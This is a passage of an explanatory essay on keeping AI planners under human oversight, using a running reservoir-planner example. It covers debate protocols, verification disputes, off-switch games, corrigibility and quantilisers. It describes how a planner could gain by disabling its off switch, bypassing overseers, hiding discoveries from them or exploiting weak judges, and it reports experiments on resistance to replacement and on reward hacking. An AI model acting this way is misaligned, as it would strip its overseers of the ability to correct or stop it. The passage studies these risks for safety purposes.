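If half the proposals are safe, an approved plan has a 99% chance of being safe, but if only one in a thousand is safe, that chance falls to about 9% with equally skilled reviewers. Training the planner to propose only reasonable-looking plans might raise $s$, the share of proposals that are safe, or it might produce unsafe plans that reviewers catch less often. The dialogue leaves open which effect would be larger.

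Nobody in the dialogue shows that safe plans are that rare for any particular task. One commenter suggests replacing "cure cancer" with other goals, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The form of the argument stays the same, but it plainly fails for chess, where ordinary programs find excellent moves without seizing anything. Another commenter proposes that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Proving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, and founding a billion-dollar company are both hard, but only the company involves competitors, customers and governments. Ranking tasks this way seems sensible, but neither commenter can say where in the ranking the danger begins.

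### Is checking easier than producing?

Many tasks fit Christiano's claim. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of a Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but anyone can check at a glance. Similarly, engineers need years to write the code for a site like Instagram, but a user can quickly see whether it works.

Wentworth thinks such examples are misleading because of how people select them. His *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* starts from NP, which is roughly the class of computational problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve. But this means only that checking is easier than solving among problems that are easy to check, which is much weaker than the claim that checking is easier in general. In his counterexample, anybody can write a program that eventually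 halts, but deciding whether a given program halts is much harder, and no single method works for every program.

A critic in the post's comments replied that the person doing the checking can refuse difficult cases. If you ask for a program that halts and get one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic, you can send it back and ask for a simpler one. An overseer only needs to be able to judge enough good plans to choose from, not every possible plan. Another commenter noted that websites already do something like this when they make users write posts in a simple markup language, because it is hard to tell harmless web code from harmful web code. A town could likewise insist that every plan use only methods its engineers know how to test, though it would then lose any better plan that relied on other methods.

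Wentworth answered that sending back doubtful cases doesn't protect you from an adversary, who will look for cases that don't seem doubtful. He argued that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The critic replied that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either, and that delegating to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That chance is enough if the system loses a lot by being caught and a missed fraud does limited damage, but not if a single missed flaw could burst the dam.

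The two came closest to agreement on software security, where a defender has to examine the whole program to find a flaw that an attacker may have hidden in one place. The critic conceded that it is much harder to confirm that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, but thought it easy to confirm a specific flaw once somebody has pointed it out. The AI researcher Jan Leike likewise says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people are poor at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but can tell much more easily whether a possible bug is real if a second AI model points it out.

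The main crux is how often a vulnerability remains hard to confirm after somebody has explained it. The critic asked for an example. He had looked through entries to a contest for "underhanded" programs, which hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once they were shown where to look. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice the hard cases even if they were common, and pointed to juries, who hear lawyers for both sides and still make many mistakes. In software, somebody who claims to have found a vulnerability can test the claim by attacking the program, but there is no comparable test for a long-term water policy.

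Confirming that a plan has no flaws left is also different from confirming a particular flaw. One commenter described a loop in which an AI points out a problem, people fix it, and the AI points out another. When the AI finds nothing more, the people still have to decide whether to believe the plan is sound.

Wentworth took the dispute further in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He claims that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find flaws he would gladly have paid to fix. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He and Christiano had argued at length about one example, single-hose portable air conditioners. Wentworth expects safety research done by AI systems to have the same kind of hidden flaws. He thinks Christiano's view that checking is generally easy is almost certainly wrong, but he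 sees a significant chance that handing most of this research to AI would succeed.

The usual reply is that a hidden defect in a refrigerator matters only if the buyer could have built a better one, and nearly nobody could. By the same reasoning, the town should compare the planner's policy with its own second-best policy, not with a perfect one. This seems right when the worst a hidden defect could do is raise the electricity bill. But when the defect could cause a disaster that the town's own clumsier policy would never have risked, the clumsier policy can be the better choice.

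### Plans that come with a test

Much of the disagreement disappears if we ask of each output whether some test exists that doesn't rely on the planner's own explanation.

| Output | Independent test | When the result arrives | What the test may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof in a formal language | A small program checks every step | Before anyone relies on it | Whether the theorem states what people meant |
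| Protein for treating cancer | Laboratory experiments, then trials | Before general use | Harm that is rare or slow |
| Forecast of next month's inflow to the reservoir | The gauge | Next month | How well the model handles extreme years |
| Large software system | Running it and attacking it | Partly before release | A flaw that nobody thinks to attack |
| Fifty-year water policy | None in advance | Over decades | Most of what matters |

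Output checks work best on formal proofs, because overseers don't have to trust the system that wrote the proof. Checking a proof in ordinary prose is less reliable, since experts have to read it and may overlook a gap.

For the protein and the forecast, overseers have to wait for real-world results, but they don't have to commit to anything while they wait. They can then decide how much to rely on the planner based on its record.

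The water policy has neither advantage, because the town has no second valley to try it in and will have lost its old choices by the time the results are in. The policy can also change the people who judge it. If it moves the families below the dam to a new settlement, their grandchildren may approve of the move because they have never known anything else. Overseers can still test parts of the policy, such as the strength of a pipe or the forecast of next year's demand for water, so they mostly have to take on trust how the parts will interact and whether people will want the result.

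### Debate between AI systems

When no independent test exists, overseers could ask a second AI system to attack the plan. Geoffrey Irving and two co-authors turned this idea into a formal proposal in 2018, under the name of debate:

1. One AI system gives an answer or proposes a plan.
2. A second system, equally capable, argues against it.
3. They take turns, and each concentrates on the part of the other's argument that looks weakest.
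4. The argument narrows to a claim small enough for a human judge to check directly.
5. The judge decides who was right, and developers use the verdict to reward the winner in training.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second objects to one step, a call to a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only needs to look up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

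*The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the 2018 result on how much this narrowing could achieve in theory. With optimal play, debate can answer any question in PSPACE before a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning that the judge's effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with memory limited in the same way, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. With a written proof from a single adviser, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, a class that most computer scientists believe is much smaller. The gain comes from repeatedly splitting the argument. If the debaters halve the disputed part in each round, they get from a million steps to one in about twenty rounds.

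Optimal play is a demanding assumption. In the 2018 result, both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real systems may detect that an argument has a flaw but be unable to locate it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

For example, suppose a number is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller candidate factors into ten ranges, and asserts that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of the ten assertions is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater has to guess a range, the dishonest one splits that range into ten more, and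 the judge never sees the mistake.

A 2024 protocol avoids the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. For the programming example, that means documenting how and why every piece of the code works, which loses most of the saving. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the roles. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true, and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one subclaim to pursue and marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's probabilities are inconsistent in that direction. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

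In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each assertion a 10% chance of being false. Whichever range the prover selects will probably contain no factor, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find either.

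The disadvantage is that an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every part of it. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is changed with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes})\le\rho\,\varepsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that the conclusion doesn't depend on a few details. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the argument that a majority do has $\rho=4$, however many studies there are. An argument that needs every one of its 100 steps has $\rho=100$, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to certain failure. Wentworth describes a product like this, which fails if any one of 100 workers makes a mistake. Many safety arguments may be more like the product than the drug studies. For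 example, a dam is safe only if its foundation, wall and spillway all hold.

The main theorem shows that a prover can earn an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ by being honest, where $d$ is the depth of the debate, if it can answer all its subclaims and has a stable argument. It also shows that if a prover always gives the wrong answer, an estimator exists that holds its average reward to at most $\eta$, a margin that the designers can choose. The computation the estimator needs grows in proportion to $1/\eta^2$.

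To tell honest from dishonest provers, $\eta$ must be smaller than $1/\rho^{d+1}$. With $\rho=4$ and a depth of only $d=5$, that limit is 1/4,096, so $1/\eta^2$ is above 16 million. The proven bound on the computation needed also rises at least eightfold with each extra subclaim per round. A trained estimator might need far less computation than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

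Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper by changing the definition of stability. Their protocol fails fairly safely, because it rejects correct arguments that have no stable form but does not accept false ones. It still relies on people to judge the last, smallest claim correctly. That is reasonable when the claim is about a version number, but if the debate about the water policy narrows to whether a certain hardship is worth a certain saving, the judge may have no small fact to look up.

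### How judges do in experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the mixed results of experiments on debate. Debate helped judges in several studies where the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. When the debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

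Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people recruited online. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life, which would consist of mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Each question had one true statement and one false one. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements over three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, a single copy of the model argued for one statement, true or false, and answered the judge's questions.

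| Condition | Correct before | Correct after | $p$-value, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

The single-adviser setup is the closest match to an official reading a plan along with the planner's own explanation of it. People who talked to the adviser did no better than chance at telling true statements from false ones.

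Debate helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The reported percentages imply about 90 judges in the debate condition and 80 with a single adviser. With groups that small, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The evidence for debate is therefore the improvement within its own group. Part of that group's low starting score came from false beliefs that the study included by design.

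Judges' stated confidence was a partial guide to their accuracy. In the pooled debate and group-discussion data, 61% of judgements after the debate were correct. Judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. An overseer who acted only when very sure would therefore leave most questions undecided and still be wrong on a quarter of the rest. Letting judges talk to each other after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, and collecting their votes separately worked better.

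These debaters had not been trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Another 2026 result is more encouraging. Training by debate led to less reward hacking (earning reward without doing the intended task) than ordinary training on an AI's feedback.

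Human judges are slow, so developers would like to use AI models instead. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, the effect of reading the debates depended heavily on the model. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read them. Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance, and the score of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

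Larger panels of AI judges didn't help by themselves. In panels of seven copies of the same model, judges in the minority who held the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those who held the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models and personas, judges abandoned the right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected the wrong one 27.8% of the time. A town that wanted AI judges would do better to mix models and personas than to add more copies of one model.

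*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests when AI judges benefit from debate. It tested debates about code and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to verify. In two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and debate had no effect. Once a critic had spoken, those judges were also tens of percentage points less likely to check the answers themselves, and they treated the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself.

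Removing the rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit while using fewer resources. Before relying on such an arrangement, developers could therefore test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. This test works only on questions whose answers they already know.

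## Keeping the power to stop or correct the planner

Even careful checks of the inputs and the plan will miss some faults, so overseers also need an override, which works only if the planner doesn't interfere with it. A planner with a fixed objective usually has a reason to disable the override, even without a survival instinct, because being switched off would stop it from achieving that objective. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

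### The off-switch game

Russell and three co-authors looked for a kind of machine that would have a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe one that aims at whatever a particular human wants, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It is considering a single action, whose value to her is $V$, and it has three options:

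- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to intervene. This is worth $E[V]$.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human, who knows $V$, then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If she always judges correctly, she allows the action exactly when $V$ is positive. Waiting is then worth $E[\max(V,0)]$, and its advantage over the better of the other two options is

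$$\Delta=E[\max(V,0)]-\max\big(E[V],\,0\big)\;\ge\;0$$

The advantage is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the machine gives some probability to both positive and negative values of $V$. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, with the human's decision as the free evidence. In Russell's example, an assistant might book an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking's value to its owner is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, there is a 60% chance that the owner agrees, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

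The planner gains by waiting for the human's decision only if that decision carries information about $V$. If the human were as likely to switch the planner off before a good action as before a bad one, waiting would be worth a weighted average of acting and switching off, which can't be better than the better of the two.

### How much human error the planner will tolerate

Real overseers make mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability $p$ and −10 otherwise, and the human judges it wrongly with probability $e$. Acting at once is worth $10p-10(1-p)=10(2p-1)$. If the planner waits, the human allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

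$$10\,p(1-e)-10\,(1-p)\,e=10(p-e)$$

Waiting is at least as good as acting when $p-e\ge 2p-1$, which means $e\le 1-p$. (If $p$ is below one half, the planner's alternative is to switch itself off, and waiting pays as long as $e\le p$.) With a human who is wrong 10% of the time, the values are:

| Planner's confidence $p$ | Act at once | Let the human decide | Most human error the planner tolerates |
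|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 5 | 40% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 7 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 8 | 8 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 8.9 | 1% |

Both $p$ and $e$ are the planner's own estimates, so a planner that underrates its overseers or overrates itself will bypass them too often.

A constant error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the planner's belief about $V$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and $q(V)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $V$, they show that

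$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E[q'(V)]-|\mu|\,P(C)$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the planner's own best guess. The subtracted term is what overruling would cost if it happened at random. The other term is the benefit from the human's tendency to stop worse actions more often, and it grows with the planner's uncertainty. When the planner is sure and the human is unreliable, $\Delta$ is negative. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler a big red off switch.

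Designers might make the planner less sure than its evidence warrants to keep it obedient. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this gave the machine a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. The machine was most valuable when its uncertainty matched its evidence.

### Fully updated deference

The table also describes what happens to one planner over time. Suppose it starts at $p=0.6$ and asks the official, who is wrong 10% of the time. If he approves, $p$ rises to about 0.93 by Bayes's rule. The next time the same action comes up, acting at once is worth 8.6, more than the 8.3 from asking again. If the official then changed his mind, and the planner treated his two verdicts as independent, they would cancel out and return $p$ to 0.6. The planner would still expect to gain 2 points by going ahead.

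Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes the general version of this problem. A planner defers because the humans know something about its objective that it doesn't. Once it has learned everything they can teach it, it has no reason to defer. A planner that can foresee this may resist being switched off today so that it can finish learning.

Suppose the reservoir planner gives equal probability to three things the officials might care about most: cheap water, flood safety and the wetland. It starts to pursue cheap water, then detects the officials walking towards the switch. It infers that cheap water was wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. If the best compromise plan would score 40 on either of them, and the officials working alone would score 60 on the right one, the planner does better by shutting down than by pursuing the compromise. But it could also block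 the switch, watch the officials until it identified the right objective, and then score 100. Even if watching them lowered that score by 30 points, the planner would choose this over shutting down, because 70 is still more than 60.

The off-switch game leaves out this option, because the human's decision is the planner's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as an important limitation. In the ±10 example, a planner that could disable the switch and study the town's records until its own judgement was wrong with probability $d$ would earn $10(p-d)$. That beats waiting for the official whenever $d$ is smaller than $e$, assuming that studying the records doesn't reduce the payoff.

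People need to be able to stop the planner because it may not learn the right objective. Arbital warns of a learning method that settles on the wrong one, after which the planner would resist correction just as if somebody had given it that objective at the start. Designers can't solve this by making the planner believe that watching people teaches it nothing about its objective, because it would then also have no reason to think that people would serve the objective well after it had shut down.

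A person's behaviour may not settle which goal they have. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers an action that is the single best one for the person's real goal but is tied for best with one other action under a different goal. An assistant that began at 50–50 between the goals and saw this action would end up only two-thirds sure of the real one, even if the person never made mistakes. A planner left with this doubt will stop deferring if it expects no further observation to help, and will optimise the average of the remaining objectives instead.

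### Russell's reply

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short exchange between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Yudkowsky. Russell says that a planner can become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers gave the true one a probability of zero. Otherwise, he says, the planner gradually approaches the truth, and until then it acts cautiously and asks permission. He sees no harm in a planner refusing to be switched off so it can keep observing, as long as observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If that isn't guaranteed, for instance because the planner is using scarce resources, it has a reason to ask about that too.

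Yudkowsky answers that a planner stops learning when gathering more evidence would lose more value than it adds, even if it is still uncertain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can currently write down, the average of the objectives it considers possible at that point would still be disastrously wrong.

Russell's fallback argument is that the learned objective need not be perfect. If maximising it gives people 99.9% of what the true objective would have given them, they are still probably far better off than without the planner. That is correct, but the 99.9% refers to results. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an objective that omits something people value can differ only slightly from the true one and still produce terrible results. The dispute is therefore about whether the planner could end up with a seriously wrong objective that no evidence would correct. Russell's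 reply works if designers can rule that out, and so far nobody has shown how.

*Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, raises a related worry that Russell's approach depends on many components each being right enough. The reviewer leans towards an agent that takes whichever action it predicts its overseer would rate highest after long reflection. He thinks errors in that prediction would be unlikely to make the agent work against its overseer. A commenter replied that such an agent would have a reason to hide any discovery its overseer would rather it hadn't made.

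### When the planner misunderstands its overseers

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), also from Russell's group, compares a robot that always obeys ordinary orders with one that treats them as evidence about what its owner wants. The obedient robot can never do better than its owner's decisions. If the owner sometimes gives a poor order, the best possible learning robot does better on average, but only by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

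That assumes the robot can represent everything the owner cares about. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that could matter to the owner, a robot whose model lacked some of the features obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. For example, a reservoir planner whose model omits the wetland would treat an order to release water in summer as a mistake, since nothing in its model could justify the order. Irrelevant extra features did little harm and made the robot more obedient.

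Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If the model often fails, something is probably missing, and the robot should keep obeying. They would eventually like robots to decide for themselves when to follow orders, but until then they want robots to err on the side of obedience.

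A faulty planner may ignore an order to shut down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example with a single sign error. An action is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. One system in ten has a bug and calculates $2+52\theta$ instead. When $\theta=1$, the action loses 50 points, but the buggy system expects to gain 54. It ignores the order to shut down because its formula gives the action a positive value whether $\theta$ is 0 or 1. Learning $\theta$ can't help, since the error is in the formula, which the system treats as certain.

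If the designers instead hard-code the system to shut down on command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the buggy system can find a route around the place where it would receive the command, it takes it, and the game has a negative value again. Carey concludes that designers shouldn't rely on the planner's uncertainty to keep the switch working, because that requires the whole set of possible objectives to be right. They should look for designs whose safety depends on much less, such as one small, verified module.

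### When the planner knows something the human doesn't

A planner can have a reason to bypass the off switch even if its objective is right and its overseer is sensible. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the human knows what the AI's action is worth. The human and the AI each see only part of the situation, but both receive the same payoff. The paper's central finding, according to *The Oversight Game*, is that private information can lead even an aligned system to resist shutdown.

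For example, suppose the planner is considering draining the reservoir. In one case out of five, its sensors show a large crack, and draining gains 50 points. In the others, they show a slow leak, and draining gains 10 points if the neighbouring town has water to sell and loses 20 if it doesn't. The town has water to sell half the time. Only the official knows whether it does, and he can't read the sensors.

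If the planner always asks, the official allows draining only when the neighbour has water, and the average result is 9. If the planner drains at once when it sees a large crack and asks only about slow leaks, the average is 14. Always asking does worse even though neither the planner nor the official has made a mistake, because the official can't take account of a crack he doesn't know about.

If the planner could show him the sensor readings, the official would make the right decision in every case, and the town would get the same 14 points with the switch intact. This gives designers a strong reason to build good ways for the planner to explain its evidence. But if the planner is so much more capable than the official that he can't understand its evidence, better ways to explain it won't help, and the incentive to bypass him remains.

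### Corrigibility as a separate requirement

The planner's calculation leaves out the possibility that its confidence comes from a fault, which its designers have to consider. Suppose the planner is at $p=0.95$ and the human is wrong 10% of the time. If the planner is sound, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5. Now suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that it is faulty, and that every action a faulty planner is this confident about actually loses 10 points. Acting at once is then worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.1 to the designers. If the planner waits, the human stops nine out of ten of the faulty actions, which cuts the average loss from 10 points to 1, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 8.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 7.55. The designers should therefore want the planner to wait, even though its own calculation favors acting.

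In this example, the designers are better off with a planner that waits if the chance of a fault is above about 5%. If a faulty action would lose 100 points instead of 10, that threshold drops to about 0.6%. This is the argument for corrigibility, which means accepting and supporting human correction even when the system expects the correction to be a mistake.

Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky set out what they wanted from such a system in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists their conditions. A corrigible agent should:

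- tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- not manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures, such as the shutdown button, if they break;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes, which includes any new systems it builds.

These conditions are hard to turn into an objective. Suppose the planner's expected score is 50 points if it keeps running, and the designers award it points for shutting down when someone presses the button. If they award 30, the planner can score higher by preventing anyone from pressing it. If they award 80, it can score higher by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. If they award exactly 50, its expected score is the same either way, so it gains nothing by repairing a broken button, and a trivial side benefit can determine what it does. In one of Carey's examples, the system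 avoids shutdown because it gains slightly by reusing the button's parts for something else.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley works on a narrower version of this problem, asking for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Competence matters because it is easy to build a useless machine that meets the other two conditions.

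Some recent proposals no longer rely on uncertainty about the objective. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks several values so that no number of points on a lower one can outweigh a higher one. The values include keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and preferring actions that people can reverse. Nayebi proves that a planner with these values is corrigible in a version of the partially observable game. In the reservoir example, it would ask about the large crack even though bypassing the official would score higher. The proof applies only to a planner that has these values, so designers who train a neural network would still have to find out whether it learned them.

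*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for converting other goals into corrigible ones. The agent evaluates each action as though it could refuse any update to its goal without penalty, and it receives that same value if it accepts the update, so it loses nothing by accepting. This resembles awarding exactly 50 points for shutting down, but the paper claims that its method meets the conditions that earlier attempts failed to meet, though it needs an extension to meet the fourth condition in the list. Unlike the off-switch game, the method doesn't require the starting goal to be "do what the human wants", which nobody knows how to specify.

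Developers can also train for corrigibility directly, without the mathematics, by rewarding a system for deferring and penalising it for avoiding shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a human override is a setback for any agent that treats its goal as settled, whatever the goal is. It calls the off-switch result, in which the agent is unsure of its goal, the strongest reply to this argument, and adds that such training could plausibly make corrigibility stable. But a system that accepted a thousand harmless interruptions in training might still resist one that would end its most important project.

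### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic published a new constitution for its AI model Claude in January 2026. The document, which Karnofsky wrote with four others, describes the character and priorities that the company tries to train into the model. In it, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". But for the current period of AI development, the company also asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining legitimate human oversight, even above Claude's broader ethical judgement if the two conflict.

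The constitution distinguishes this from blind obedience. Claude may disagree openly and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. It should not lie, commit sabotage or escape monitoring to stop Anthropic from pausing or retraining it. The main reason is that training is still imperfect, so a model could have harmful values or mistaken beliefs without knowing it, and people need to be able to notice and correct them. The constitution accepts that this may keep Claude from resisting in cases where resisting would have been right. Anthropic says it hopes to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows.

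This is the same calculation the designers made in the previous example. Waiting slightly reduces what a sound planner achieves, but it prevents most of the damage from a faulty one. The calculation applies even to a model with good values, because neither the model nor the company can yet prove that its values are good.

### Training models to be virtuous or subordinate

One experiment suggests that good character and acceptance of correction don't always go together. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on three constitutions. The "virtuous" one draws on Aristotle's ethics and encourages excellence, honesty, justice, autonomy and a sense of self-worth. The "subordinate" one adapts Aristotle's account of the natural slave and instructs the model to obey human authority and accept its assigned function. The "generic" one instructs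 the model to be helpful and harmless.

They used the constitutions to criticise and rewrite a model's answers, then trained models on the rewritten answers. Most of the work used Mistral-7B, a small open model, and they repeated the main tests with two larger ones. They measured two kinds of risk. For ordinary misuse, they counted how often a model helped with requests such as making weapons or spreading misinformation. For what they call existential risk, they used three tests:

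- They asked whether the model would endorse each of 779 statements about matters such as gaining power or escaping human monitoring.
- In 50 scenarios, another AI model played someone with plausible authority who pressed the model over several turns to give up some control or resource.
- In 240 scenarios, the model read staff emails about a plan to replace or restrict it. A judge model then scored whether it acted against the plan, by anything from asking for reconsideration to blackmail.

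The virtuous models scored worst on existential risk and the subordinate models scored best. The order was reversed for misuse, where the subordinate models complied with harmful requests more often than the virtuous ones. Further training a generic model on virtuous examples made it endorse more of the risky statements without making it less safe against misuse, and further training on subordinate examples had the opposite effects.

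The existential-risk result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The virtuous constitution praises autonomy, so it isn't surprising that models trained on it resisted control more. The tests also count a polite request for reconsideration as acting against a decision, and a wish to become more creative as a risky trait. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show what ultimate goals such a system would have. They relied on AI judges and fine-tuned the models only on example answers, without the reinforcement learning that companies add.

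The experiment also didn't test Anthropic's combination of good character with a separate priority on accepting correction. But it gives some reason to doubt that good character alone would make a model let people switch it off. The misuse result seems more reliable, because it has a simple explanation. A model that complies against its own judgement will also comply with people who want to do harm.

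### The cost of always yielding

The main objection to corrigibility is that a planner that always yields will yield to mistaken and malicious overseers too. Overseers' mistakes do more harm as the planner gets better. In the ±10 example, with a sound planner at $p=0.95$, the town loses half a point per decision if its overseer is wrong 10% of the time, and 3.5 points if the overseer is wrong 40% of the time. A town with such overseers would give up a lot to guard against a fault the planner may not have.

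Malicious overseers are more dangerous, but what they can do depends on which commands the planner accepts. A planner can always accept a command to stop without accepting every other order. For example, it can refuse an official's order to flood a valley and still let that official switch it off. The damage from a stop is limited to whatever happens when the planner does nothing. That may be serious if the planner is halfway through emptying a cracked reservoir, so it needs a safe way to stop, such as handing control of the sluices to the engineers.

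Letting overseers change the planner is riskier than letting them stop it. An official who can't persuade the planner to flood the valley might retrain it until it no longer refuses, and a fully corrigible planner would help with the retraining. The four conditions of 2015 don't prevent this, because they cover how the planner behaves towards its programmers but don't specify who the programmers are or what they want. The protection has to come from rules for the overseers. The town could let any one official stop the planner but require several to agree before anyone changes its objective.

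## Planners that search less hard or assume the worst

A corrigible planner can still do harm before anyone corrects it, because one large error in its inputs may lead it to rank a terrible plan first. Designers can limit this damage by changing how the planner chooses, even if they never find the error, but the planner will then also miss some very good plans.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

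Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a planner called a quantiliser, described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It starts from a trusted source of plans, such as those human engineers would propose, weighted by how likely the engineers are to propose each one. It ranks the plans by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q=1$ it imitates the engineers. As $q$ shrinks, it gets closer to always picking the best plan they might propose.

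Let $D(a)$ be the probability that the source proposes plan $a$, and $Q(a)$ the probability that the quantiliser picks it. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$ under the source. The quantiliser drops all the others and divides by $q$ so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was. If $c(a)$ is the harm a plan does, and harm is never negative, then

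$$E_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac{E_D[c]}{q}$$

If one in a million of the engineers' plans leads to disaster, a quantiliser with $q=0.01$ has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing such a plan. This holds even if nobody can tell which plans are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has inspected the apples.

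The choice of $q$ matters a lot in the earlier example of 1,000 reservoir plans, ten of which exploit loopholes in the objective. Suppose the source is equally likely to propose each plan, and true values and ordinary scoring errors each have a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Rule | Chance of picking a loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 100% | 0 |
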